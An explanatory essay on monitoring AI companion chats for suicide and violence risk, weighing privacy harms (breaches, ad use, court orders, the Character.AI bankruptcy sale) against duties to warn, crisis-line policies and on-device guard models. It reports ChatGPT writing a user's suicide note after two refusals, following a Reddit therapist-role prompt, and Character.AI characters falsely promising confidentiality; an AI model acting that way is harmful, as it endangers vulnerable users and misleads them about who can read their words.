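The best evidence concerns the more modest goal of getting people in crisis to use crisis services. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock published a randomised trial in 2019 on Koko, an online peer-support service. Software identified people whose posts suggested they were in crisis, and all of these people received details of crisis services. Half also received a short automated exchange that addressed their reasons for not wanting to call. Among those who answered a follow-up a few hours later, people who had received the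 exchange were 23% more likely to report using a crisis service.

The trial suggests that automated detection can lead to a useful response, even if no one else is told. But only about 41% of participants answered the follow-up, and it measured their use of crisis services, not whether they survived. The trial also tested what to say to people after detecting a crisis, and didn't compare monitoring with no monitoring.

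Measuring the effect on deaths would take a very large trial because suicide is rare, even among people who talk about it. In the US, about 14 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction from that rate at the conventional 5% significance threshold, researchers would need to follow about 11 million people in each of two groups for a year. A trial limited to high-risk users could be much smaller, but researchers would have to identify those users with the same imperfect software.

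OpenAI has enough users to run such a study. It already introduces some features gradually, so it could choose at random who gets an alert feature early and compare them with people who get it later. Even without data on deaths, it could measure emergency visits, or ask users and their trusted contacts whether an alert had helped. To count deaths, researchers would have to match ChatGPT accounts with official death records, which would require OpenAI or its partners to link users' real identities to very private conversations.

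## What users risk when a provider holds their conversations

Conversations a provider stores can reach people the user never chose to tell, such as contractors, hackers, advertisers, lawyers, the police or whoever buys the company. Each kind of disclosure has already happened with a chatbot or a mental health service.

### Contractors and hackers

In addition to safety reviewers, companies pay people to read chats and grade the replies to help improve their models. In August 2025, contract workers told *Business Insider* that they had read real conversations with Meta's AI in which users gave their names, phone numbers and email addresses, and sometimes sent explicit photos. Some of these users were treating the chatbot as a friend, therapist or partner. Meta said it had strict rules on who could see personal data. The account comes from a handful of workers, so it doesn't show how often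 reviewers see such material.

A leak can expose far more people at once. Also in August 2025, researchers at the security news site Cybernews found an unprotected server belonging to two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat. Anyone with its address could read the messages passing through it. The server exposed about 43 million messages and more than 600,000 images and videos from roughly 400,000 users. The data did not include names or email addresses but did include IP addresses and device identifiers, which someone could match with records from other leaks.

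When hackers broke into the companion site Muah.AI in 2024, they got 1.9 million email addresses along with the prompts users had written, many of them sexual. Having both makes blackmail easier, because the blackmailer knows what someone wrote and how to reach them. In December 2024, Futurism reported that Character.AI, a larger service, appeared to have accidentally let users see each other's chat histories.

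The clearest example of the harm comes from psychotherapy. In 2020, a blackmailer who had the records of about 33,000 patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of clinics, demanded money from the company. He then emailed patients individually, threatening to publish their therapy notes unless they each paid €200 in bitcoin. Companion chats can be just as intimate, and they record the user's own words.

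### Advertising and training

Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose which posts and ads to show them. At launch, the policy did not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea, and people elsewhere could avoid it only by not using the assistant. Meta said it would not base ads on conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics. Keeping that promise depends on software recognising the subject, and it could miss a health concern in a message like "I don't see the point of tomorrow", which doesn't mention health directly.

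An advertising company can learn something sensitive without reading any messages. BetterHelp, an online therapy service, promised to keep users' health information private, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that in 2017 and 2018 BetterHelp uploaded the email addresses of more than 7 million visitors and users to Facebook, which matched over 4 million of them to accounts. Facebook could then tell that these people had looked for therapy. In 2023, the FTC banned BetterHelp from sharing health data for advertising and made it pay $7.8 million in refunds, or roughly $10 per eligible customer. BetterHelp did not admit wrongdoing and said its practices were standard in the industry.

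Crisis Text Line, an American charity that counsels people by text message, gave anonymised conversations to Loris.ai, a company it had founded and partly owned. Loris used what it learned from them to build customer service software. Users had agreed to this by accepting long terms of service, which few people would read in the middle of a crisis. *Politico* reported the arrangement on January 28, 2022. Three days later, the charity ended it and asked Loris to delete the data. Nobody appears to have been identified, but the case shows that even a charity can find a commercial use for crisis conversations.

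Companies can also use chats to train models. According to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Character.AI discloses that it trains its models on users' interactions and that this data may contain personal information. A model sometimes memorises pieces of its training data, and another user may be able to get it to reproduce them.

### Courts and police

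A court can stop a provider from deleting chats even if the user has no connection to the case. *The New York Times* is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to know whether people used ChatGPT to get around its paywall. On May 13, 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats that users had deleted and "temporary" chats that OpenAI normally removes within 30 days. It did not apply to business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise or to developers whose contracts bar OpenAI from storing their data.

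OpenAI objected, but a more senior judge upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement between the two sides that the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved, so users who had deleted chats that summer had no way to get them erased.

In November 2025, the magistrate judge in the same case ordered a larger disclosure, requiring OpenAI to give the news organisations a random sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The senior judge upheld the order in January 2026. Only the lawyers and experts in the case may see the conversations. Removing names reduces the risk, but a long conversation about a user's job, town and divorce may still identify them.

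The police can also ask a provider for a user's data even if the provider has reported nothing. In October 2025, *Forbes* described what it believed was the first known US warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. An undercover agent was investigating a site for child sexual abuse material, and a suspect mentioned two harmless prompts he had given ChatGPT, one of them about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. The agents asked OpenAI who had typed the prompts, and OpenAI handed over data on the account. The agents had already identified the man in other ways, so the chats may not have been essential.

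In that case, the agents had good reason to look for the user, and most people would probably want OpenAI to comply. But the agents started with a piece of text and asked who had written it, and a provider can answer that only if it stores conversations in a searchable form.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, and set out to sell nearly everything it owned. According to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, lawsuits from at least seven families who blamed its chatbots for suicides or mental health harm hastened its financial decline.

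State attorneys general say Character.AI holds the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) describes conversations about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, some of them with characters presented as therapists or doctors. Each chat is linked to the user's profile and IP address. The data also includes risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. If those scores came from safety monitoring, the monitoring created another sensitive record that the company could sell.

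Character.AI has about 12 million monthly users worldwide, who typically spend two hours a day on the platform. It has at least 9 million more accounts in the US alone than monthly users worldwide. Some people have several accounts, but many others have presumably stopped using the service and left their conversations behind.

Character.AI's chatbots told users that their conversations were confidential. When two consumer groups tested a "therapist" character, it said, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, quoted another reply that called the chat "a safe, confidential space". A language model generated these replies to suit the conversation, and no lawyer had approved them, but a lonely 14-year-old would have had little reason to doubt them.

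The privacy policy stated that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but it also allowed the company to disclose personal information in some circumstances and to transfer it if the business was sold. The US Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on July 1, while already looking for a buyer.

That ambiguity matters legally because US law restricts how a bankrupt company can sell personal data if its privacy policy forbids passing that data to outsiders. The sale must either be consistent with the policy or have the court's approval after a consumer privacy ombudsman has been appointed to advise on it. Character.AI argued that its policy already permitted the transfer, according to anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). On October 30, the judge encouraged the company to consider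 an ombudsman but did not require one. By November 18, he had ordered the appointment, after the US Trustee and a coalition of states pressed for it. The US Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert, who must report to the court before any sale.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed on November 13. The next day, Character.AI chose it as the "stalking horse", the bidder whose offer sets the minimum for an auction. The LLC offered $10 million for the consumer app and the rest of the business that Disney was not seeking to license. Character.AI asked the court to keep the LLC's financial backer secret. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge refused and that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

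Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, describes the contract that Character.AI and the buyer signed on November 16. It required a court order that would let Character.AI transfer the chats without anyone's further consent and protect the buyer from liability for earlier conversations. Character.AI made promises about users' consent and age checks, but those would expire when the sale closed. The buyer made no commitments about how it would handle privacy or safety after the sale.

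The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected in late November. They argued that the buyer could ignore requests to delete data and sell the chats again without telling anyone. They asked the court to exclude minors' chats and other sensitive data from any sale. Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst, had told Smalley in October that the old policy would bind a buyer until users agreed to a change. If she is right, users have more protection than the contract suggests, but they might have to go to court to enforce it.

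Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid that Character.AI valued at over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The cash comes to less than $1.20 per US account, and it also pays for the brand, the apps and the AI models. Disney won a separate licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million.

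Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) disputes that this is a sale to a data buyer. The company says the chats will move with the platform so that people can keep their characters and histories. This is a reasonable point. A sale that left out all the chats would protect users' privacy, but many would be distressed to lose a companion they had talked to for years.

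The company also said that no accounts belonging to under-18s, or data associated with them, would go to the buyer. This is a substantial concession to the states, but it has gaps:

- A 15-year-old who gave a false age may have an account that counts as an adult's.
- Someone who joined at 16 and is now 19 has an adult account that contains a child's conversations. The states wanted to exclude chats that users had written as minors, which is a broader category.
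- The buyer gets the AI models, which may have learned from minors' chats.
- The announcement did not promise that anyone would delete the data left behind.

As of December 5, the judge had not decided whether to approve the sale because the court had moved its hearing from December 3 and 4 to December 7 and 8. He could still restrict what the buyer does with the chats. If he approves the sale, the company expects to complete it around December 31.

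The bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe shows how a court can help protect customers' data. In 2025 the data went to a nonprofit led by the company's co-founder, which promised to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data. About 1.9 million customers had already asked 23andMe to delete theirs. Deleting data is a harder choice for users of AI companions, because it may also erase the companion's memory of them.

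### Whether being watched makes people hold back

Even if a stored conversation never leaks, the possibility of someone reading it can affect what people write. There is fairly good evidence of this effect in medicine and interviews, but little for AI companions. If monitoring stops suicidal users from talking about suicide, a provider may detect fewer of the people it wants to help.

In the most relevant experiment, from 1997, Ford, Millstein and colleagues played a recording of a doctor's appointment to 562 high school students in California. Some students heard the doctor promise complete confidentiality, some heard a promise with exceptions, such as a risk of serious harm, and the rest heard nothing about confidentiality. The researchers then asked the students what they would do if they were the patient.

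| What the doctor said about confidentiality | Students willing to return for another visit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% |
| Confidential, with exceptions | 62% |
| Completely confidential | 72% |

With either promise, 46.5% of students were willing to discuss sensitive subjects such as mental health, compared with 39% when the doctor promised nothing. A promise with exceptions is close to what ChatGPT offers a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's. The results suggest that the exceptions discourage some teenagers, but that explaining the rules is better than not mentioning them. However, the students only imagined an appointment, and teenagers may treat a chatbot differently from a doctor.

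A 2014 study by Lucas, Gratch and colleagues came closer to a companion user's situation. Adults talked about their lives to an animated interviewer on a screen. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer, and others that a person in another room did. Those who believed it was only a computer were less afraid of opening up, showed more sadness and seemed more willing to disclose. Companion users who learn that staff may read flagged chats might also become more guarded, though probably to a lesser degree, because a small chance of later review is less intrusive than a live listener.

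Penney (2016) also offers evidence from a real event, comparing traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after Edward Snowden's revelations about US government surveillance in June 2013. Views fell suddenly and then kept declining. The study was not a randomized experiment, so other events may have contributed, and people may not fear a chatbot company the way they fear an intelligence agency.

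Blanchard and Farber (2020) surveyed 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. About 70% said they feared the practical consequences of disclosure, above all being sent to hospital against their will. This suggests that people may care more about what happens after they disclose such thoughts than about whether someone is listening. If so, a policy of offering a crisis line would discourage fewer people from disclosing them than a policy of calling the police. But the survey included only people who had concealed their thoughts, so it can't show how many others spoke up despite the same fear.

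Applying this to companions requires inference, because no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned companion users to be told that staff could or could not read their chats and then compared what they disclosed. Heavy use of Character.AI during years of bad publicity suggests that many people keep talking anyway, but hours of use don't show what they leave out. Some people may also write to a monitored chatbot partly because they hope someone will notice.

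### What a local model removes, and what remains

If a companion runs on the user's device and uploads nothing, no company has the chats, so no one can obtain them through a company. Courts and the police can still try to get them from the user. Hosted services could provide some of the same protection by deleting chats sooner. The table compares a local model with a hosted service that deletes chats after 30 days.

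| Route | Local model, nothing uploaded | Hosted service, chats deleted after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors | Removed | They can still read recent chats, and any copies they have saved |
| Breach at the provider | Removed | Exposes recent chats only |
| Advertising and training | Removed | Little change, because the provider can use a chat before deleting it |
| Court order | A court can still order the user to hand over chats | Covers recent chats, unless the court suspends deletion |
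| Police request | Police can still seize the device | Covers recent chats and account details |
| Sale of the company | Removed | The buyer gets recent chats and any models trained on older ones |
| Someone with access to the device | Remains | Remains while the user is logged in, but only for recent chats |

The last row matters most to people whose main threat is someone they know. An abusive partner who can unlock a phone may find a conversation about leaving, with no need to hack a company. A local program can make this easier by saving chats as ordinary files. LM Studio, for example, stores them in a folder that anyone logged in to the computer can open. Spyware can also copy the screen or record what the user types, whether the model is local or not.

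One advantage of a hosted service is that someone whose phone is stolen can log out of ChatGPT remotely, which they can't do with files on a laptop. But a partner who knows the password to a hosted account can read the conversations from anywhere, even after the user has moved out.

A local model doesn't keep chats out of court. When the FBI searched the home of Bradley Heppner, an American executive charged with fraud, it seized documents recording his conversations with Claude about his defence. In February 2026, a federal judge ruled that they were not protected by attorney-client privilege. One of his reasons was that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data, so Heppner couldn't reasonably expect confidentiality. That reason would not apply to a local model, but the judge also reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, and neither is a local model.

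Users can reduce these risks by encrypting the disk, putting a separate passcode on the app, keeping chats out of cloud backups and deleting old conversations. None of this helps much if a partner forces them to unlock the phone. For someone in that position, an app that saves no history may be safer than one that keeps everything locally.

Deleting chats sooner would help heavy users most. Someone who talked to Character.AI for two hours a day over two years would have about 1,460 hours of conversation on its servers. If the company deleted chats after 30 days, a hacker or a buyer would get at most 60 hours, about 4% of the total. A month after a user stopped, the company would have none of their chats left to sell.

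People expect a companion to remember them. A provider could delete the full transcripts and keep only short notes, such as the fact that the user's mother died in March. The notes would still be sensitive, though they would reveal much less than every message the user had written about her. Deleting the transcripts would also leave the provider's reviewers with less of the older context.

Deleting data does not remove what a model has already learned from it. The FTC has sometimes required companies to delete the models as well as the data. In 2022, it made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, delete models built with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children under 13 without proper consent. Jones argues that the bankruptcy court should pause the sale of Character.AI's models until the court knows which data went into them.

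## When an outsider should be told

When a reviewer reads "I don't see the point of tomorrow" and believes the user is serious, the reviewer has to choose between keeping the user's confidence and telling someone. Therapists and crisis lines faced this choice long before chatbots existed, and they still disagree about it.

The basic argument for telling an outsider is that people can recover from a broken confidence but not from a death. Most opponents accept this but doubt that telling prevents deaths, since the help may do harm and people who fear a report may stop confiding in anyone. Some also believe that an adult has the right to decide who knows, whatever the consequences.

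### The Tarasoff case

In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to help commit Poddar to a hospital. The officers thought Poddar seemed rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then ordered that nobody take further steps to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her in October.

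This is her parents' account, which the court assumed to be true to decide whether they could sue. In 1974, the Supreme Court of California ruled that the therapists had a duty to warn her. It reheard the case and replaced that ruling with *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), which set out a broader duty to protect. If a therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step. Telling the police may not be enough, since Poddar's therapists had done that.

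The law doesn't normally require anyone to warn a stranger about another person's plans. The court made an exception for therapists because they have a special relationship with their patients. Earlier courts had similarly held doctors responsible for failing to warn families about a patient's infectious disease. The court found no special relationship between Poddar and the campus police, so the officers had no duty to warn Tarasoff.

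The American Psychiatric Association objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court replied that it expected reasonable skill, not perfection, and that some unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. But it also told therapists not to reveal threats routinely, because patients carry out few of them.

Justice Stanley Mosk would have limited the duty to therapists who had actually predicted violence. He wrote that blaming them for failing to predict it would lead into "the wonderland of clairvoyance". Justice William Clark rejected the duty altogether, predicting that it would cause "a net increase in violence". He expected some potentially violent people to avoid therapy and others to hide their thoughts from their therapists. He also expected therapists to protect themselves by issuing warnings or committing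 harmless patients.

Some evidence suggests that Clark was right. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states that adopted such duties at different times and estimated that mandatory duties increased homicides by about 5%. States differ in many other ways, so the estimate is far from conclusive.

### How far the comparison goes

An AI provider can know about a threat, as Moore did, and act on it. The Chinese technology outlet AppSo (2026) argues that chatbots recreate the therapists' dilemma on a larger scale. But the two situations differ in three important ways.

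OpenAI doesn't examine or treat its users. Under the court's reasoning in Tarasoff, it may be closer to the campus police, who also heard about the threat but had no duty to warn. A companion that calls itself a therapist weakens this defence, because users may trust it as they would a real one. The lack of a treatment relationship also matters more legally than ethically. If Poddar had told a bartender about his plan, most people would think the bartender should have spoken up.

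A provider also sees only text. Moore could watch Poddar's face, ask him questions and consult a colleague who had examined him. OpenAI's reviewers may have months of conversation to read, more than most therapists have in their notes, but in text a crime writer's research can look a lot like a real plan.

The biggest difference between a therapist and a provider is scale. A therapist with a few dozen patients might give a few unnecessary warnings over a career, while a provider's software could flag about a thousand harmless people for each real attacker. Clark's objection is also stronger for chatbots, because a user who distrusts ChatGPT can download a local model the same evening.

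Mosk's narrower rule therefore suits a provider better than the majority's. Under it, a company wouldn't be at fault merely because its software missed a threat among a billion users. But if a trained reviewer read a conversation and concluded that the user seriously intended to hurt someone, the company would have to act. Tumbler Ridge would still have been a hard case, because some of OpenAI's employees reached that conclusion but its leaders didn't.

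### When crisis lines act without consent

For suicide, crisis lines are a closer comparison than therapists, because they also deal with huge numbers of strangers they can't see. The 988 Lifeline, the main US line, received 23.3 million contacts in its first four years, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026).

The 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2022) requires counsellors to ask everyone about suicide. A person is at "imminent risk" if they will probably kill or seriously harm themselves very soon unless someone acts. Counsellors must look for the least invasive way to keep that person safe, ideally with their agreement. They send emergency services without consent only as a last resort. A supervisor must be available at all hours and review every dispatch afterwards.

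Other lines have different rules. The table includes two British ones, Samaritans and CALM, whose rules are in CALM's *Helpline confidentiality policy*. It also includes Trans Lifeline, an American service staffed by transgender people, which explains its position in *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?*

| Crisis line | When it may act without an adult caller's consent |
|---|---|
| 988 Lifeline | An attempt is under way, or suicide is imminent and the caller won't or can't take steps to stay safe |
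| Samaritans | The caller can't make decisions about their own safety, for example because they have lost consciousness |
| CALM | An attempt is under way and the caller has already given the details that emergency services need, or self-harm has become life-threatening |
| Trans Lifeline | Never for suicide risk alone, but it reports credible threats to other people and follows child-abuse laws |

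Samaritans volunteers can't see a caller's phone number, so callers can stay anonymous by not giving their details. Someone with a chatbot account has less control, because the provider already has their email address and perhaps their payment card details.

988 Lifeline (2024) defends its policy by arguing that a service that exists to prevent suicide must act when someone has begun an attempt or is about to. Trans Lifeline argues that armed police can injure or kill the person they came to help, that a hospital bill can leave a poor caller homeless, and that callers speak openly only if they know nobody will be sent. In its 2015 survey of about 800 trans people, one in five had been through an involuntary psychiatric hold. The survey doesn't show how common such holds are among callers in general.

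According to Trans Lifeline's *Crisis Hotlines & Transgender Callers* (2023), most lines' policies also forbid counsellors from telling callers that help is on the way. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact is more open, since it tells users that it may alert someone.

### What happens after the call

Crisis lines rarely send emergency services without the caller's consent. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) analysed nearly 2 million calls to 988 centres and their predecessors from late 2019 to 2023. The centres sent emergency services in about 2% of calls and recorded an involuntary dispatch in fewer than 1% of calls. About a quarter of the calls that counsellors judged to involve imminent risk ended in an involuntary dispatch.

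Callers can't easily predict what a counsellor will do. In 2007 data, the share of calls leading to a dispatch ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across four centres. In a 2023 poll that Drapeau cites, 41% of US adults worried that using 988 would bring the police.

Doing too little is also dangerous. Researchers who listened to crisis calls in 2003 and 2004 heard 33 suicide attempts in progress, and the centres sent emergency services to only six. Eight callers changed their minds, but in ten cases the counsellors did not try to start a rescue. These findings led to the first guidelines for callers at imminent risk.

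The evidence on what happens after a dispatch is mostly about involuntary hospital stays. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) studied people whom doctors evaluated for commitment in the county around Pittsburgh. The county assigned doctors more or less at random, and some committed more people than others, so the paper could compare similar patients who received different decisions.

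When doctors would have disagreed about whether to commit a patient, involuntary commitment increased the risk of death by suicide or overdose and of criminal charges in the following months, according to Psychiatry at the Margins' *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds*. MindSite News' *In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good* reports that such patients made up about 40% of those committed. The finding doesn't apply to the other 60%, whose cases were clearer.

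Hospitalization may help in the most urgent cases. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* (2026) reports that among US veterans who had attempted suicide in the past day, those who were hospitalized had a lower risk of another attempt over the next year. The study found no such benefit for people who had only thought about suicide or whose attempt was two to seven days old.

A police visit has its own dangers. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* (2025) cites research linking police involvement in mental health crises to arrests, injuries and shootings.

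None of these studies involved a chatbot company, but they suggest that acting without consent is much easier to justify once someone has begun a suicide attempt than when they are having suicidal thoughts.

### An adult who may harm themselves

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know that she was suicidal, but she had told ChatGPT. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), she had used a prompt from Reddit to make it act as a therapist called Harry. Months after her death, her friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation on Rottenberg's laptop.

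ChatGPT had suggested professional help, a safety plan and 988. It refused twice to write her suicide note, but wrote it when she asked a third time. A reviewer would rarely see a clearer warning. OpenAI did not launch Trusted Contact until 15 months later.

Rottenberg's case is a strong argument for telling someone. She was living with her parents, who were already trying to help her, and her father is a psychologist who studies depression. If OpenAI had alerted them, they would at least have known how serious the danger was.

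However, if she had thought ChatGPT could alert them, she might have told it nothing or switched to a chatbot that nobody monitored. Her prompt instructed ChatGPT to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals, according to Scripps News. ChatGPT suggested some anyway, according to the log that NPR read. She had also hidden her suicidal thoughts from her therapist.

But Rottenberg might not have been worse off if she had said nothing to ChatGPT. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes she would have been more likely to open up to the people around her without the chatbot, though Reiley had earlier told Scripps News that this was something "we won't and can't know". Even if Reiley is right about her daughter, a user who has nobody else might lose the only place where they talk about what they are going through.

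The privacy argument for adults is strongest when it rests on self-determination rather than on a guess about what Rottenberg would have done. Adults can refuse treatment for a fatal illness, and they normally decide who knows about their health. The Listening Place, a British service for suicidal people, cites self-determination as a reason to get visitors' permission before sharing what they say.

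The best reply is that a wish to die may not be a settled decision. It can pass, and people may be hiding it out of shame from those who would want to help. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who was suicidal as a young adult, told NPR that many people in this position eventually find someone they can trust, even though it had seemed impossible.

Whiteside would first have asked Rottenberg what set off the thoughts and why she couldn't tell her therapist. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, suggested that a trained person could join the chat and offer help. In August 2025, OpenAI was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT.

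Having a person join the conversation would be a better first step than alerting a relative or the police. The user would know that the person had joined, could end the conversation, and would still decide whether to tell anyone else. Calling emergency services without consent would remain a last resort for someone who had begun an attempt or was about to.

### A threat to someone else

Self-determination is a much weaker argument when the user threatens another person, who has not agreed to take the risk. Even Trans Lifeline, which won't send an ambulance to a suicidal caller who refuses one, contacts the authorities about a credible threat to a third party.

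A recent case in Florida began much like Tarasoff's. Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old Goldman Sachs analyst, told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described waiting for her outside her gym and said that she didn't know about his threats. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the chats to the county sheriff. Detectives compared them with messages Zhou had sent the woman and arrested him on May 29, 2026.

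AppSo reports that Zhou pleaded guilty in August to three charges, including stalking. A judge sentenced him to eight years' probation and banned him from owning a gun or contacting the woman he stalked. His lawyer said he had no gun and no criminal record, so nobody can know whether he would have attacked her. But he had kept contacting her from temporary numbers after she tried to block him, which gave the police evidence from outside the chats that he was pursuing a real person.

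Most conversations that mention violence lack such evidence. The privacy argument is that a provider can't reliably distinguish people like Zhou from the many others who are angry, writing fiction or trying to talk themselves out of something. If it reports someone in the last group, it may end the conversation that was calming them down. Mistaken reports can also bring armed police to the home of someone who was never dangerous.

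These are good reasons to set a high threshold for reporting, but not to rule it out. A provider should report a threat when a trained reviewer finds it credible and there is a person or place the police could protect.

The Tarasoff case also raises the question of who will warn the intended victim. OpenAI's published process goes no further than the police, and neither did the warning about Poddar. The company may not know who the victim is, and a mistaken warning could terrify someone over a stranger's fantasy. The police are usually better placed to warn the victim, but the company could at least ask them to consider it and give them any information that identifies the victim.

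### A child

The case for telling someone else about a user's self-harm is stronger when the user is a child. Children have less experience of despair passing, and their parents already make most medical decisions for them. A parent can also stay with the child overnight and take them to a doctor. Samaritans applies its safeguarding exceptions to all callers under 18, but only to some adults.

Teenagers have their own interest in confidentiality, though, because some won't ask for help without it. In the experiment with recorded doctor's appointments, fewer students were willing to return when the promise of confidentiality had exceptions. The parent may also be the problem. Trans Lifeline says some young callers had told another line they were suicidal, and the intervention that followed outed them as trans to their families. Some then faced abuse, rejection or sudden homelessness. An alert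 without a transcript reduces this risk, but a worried parent will probably ask questions the teenager doesn't want to answer.

According to Stand with Trans' *Trans Lifeline Library*, some services never contact emergency services without permission, whatever the caller's age. That policy goes too far when a 12-year-old has begun a suicide attempt. Even helplines that would override a child's wishes often can't. Staff interviewed for *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People* (2022) described being unable to act because the person had not given their details.

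A provider with linked accounts doesn't have this problem, but its alert may go to the wrong adult. Samaritans can contact an ambulance, the police or social services, depending on the danger, whereas ChatGPT alerts the linked parent. If a child's father is abusive, alerting him could be worse than alerting no one.

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was exploring whether teenagers could choose a trusted emergency contact, with their parents' oversight. A teenager might choose an aunt or a school counsellor. This would make asking for help less frightening, as long as the parents couldn't veto everyone except themselves. If a child's life were in immediate danger, the provider should still alert a parent or emergency services, and if the child had described abuse, it should alert emergency services rather than the parent.

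### Consent given in advance

For adults, the least intrusive solution is to ask them to name a trusted contact before anything goes wrong. A user who names her sister chooses, while she is well, who should know if she is in danger. She gives up some privacy voluntarily, and the message goes to someone she expects to help.

AI companions have an advantage over crisis lines in getting an emergency contact, because they may have months of ordinary conversation to ask for one. A hotline has to ask during the crisis, when callers have little patience for such questions. Counsellors usually ask before the first session, according to *Challenges and recommendations for mental health providers during the COVID-19 pandemic*.

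A contact named in advance can sometimes be sent instead of an ambulance. Callers to Canada's National Overdose Response Service, a phone line for people who use drugs, can arrange this. *Characteristics and Risk of Adverse Mental Health Events* reports 28 mental health emergencies on the line between December 2020 and April 2023. Staff handled 18 by talking to the caller, and ten needed someone to go in person. First responders still went to eight of those ten, so named contacts rarely replaced them.

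Telling users in advance that someone may contact them doesn't guarantee that they can be reached. Glasner, Michero and Stewart tested a mental health chatbot called Sona in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (2026). Sona told users beforehand that a clinician would try to reach them if their answers raised safety concerns. Clinicians first tried about 11 minutes after an alert, on average, but reached only 25 of 81 people in the first phase and 73 of 172 in the second. The protocol called for clinicians to request a welfare check from local emergency services if they judged someone to be at acute risk and couldn't confirm that the person was safe. Someone who agrees to have a relative called should know whether the police might come if the relative doesn't answer.

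Advance consent also doesn't cover people who never sign up. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption" but did not say how many people used it. Wilcox pointed out that a user can open a second account without a contact, and that being turned down by the person they ask could add to their distress. Rottenberg might not have enrolled, because she was hiding her suicidal thoughts from the people she would probably have named. Advance consent doesn't work for threats to others either, because someone planning an attack has no reason to choose a person to stop it.

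Users may also withdraw their consent during a crisis. A provider could wait a day before removing a contact, which would give the user's earlier decision some force. But if the contact were a partner who had become violent, the delay could be dangerous. As a compromise, the provider could let users replace a contact immediately but make them wait a day to go without one.

More people would probably enrol if providers asked every adult setting up a companion to accept or decline the feature. Users with nobody to name could choose a crisis service instead, if one agreed to contact them. Wilcox wants companies such as OpenAI to work more closely with 988, which could be a starting point. The service would need enough counsellors to call people who had not called it, and users would need to know when it would send the police.

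## Safety functions that can run on the device

An AI companion running on the user's phone can detect a crisis, suggest a helpline and offer to contact a family member without a company reading the chat. This requires a guard model small enough to run alongside the companion, and a plan for what happens when the guard model flags a crisis. Developers have built and tested most of these parts, mainly on servers, but nobody seems to have published a test of the whole sequence on a phone.

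### From a message to a crisis line

For example, a user says goodbye to her companion on Tuesday and writes the next day, "I don't see the point of tomorrow." Before the companion replies, the app passes her message and the conversation so far to the guard model.

*MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard built for this job at Sword Health, a digital health company. The guard classifies each of the user's messages as safe, a risk of self-harm, or a risk of harm to others. "I'm drowning in work" should count as safe, and so should depression without suicidal thoughts. The guard uses only the current conversation, so the app would have to save a short note about Tuesday's goodbye and add it to the guard's input.

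The guard is a small language model. The app's risk score is the probability that the guard gives to the word "unsafe" where it would write its label. The app raises a flag if the score is above the developer's cut-off.

A classifier will flag some figures of speech, so a second model can check each flag. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) used a 4-billion-parameter version of the Sword Health classifier to raise flags. They then asked a reasoning model whether the danger was current, or the user was exaggerating or describing the past.

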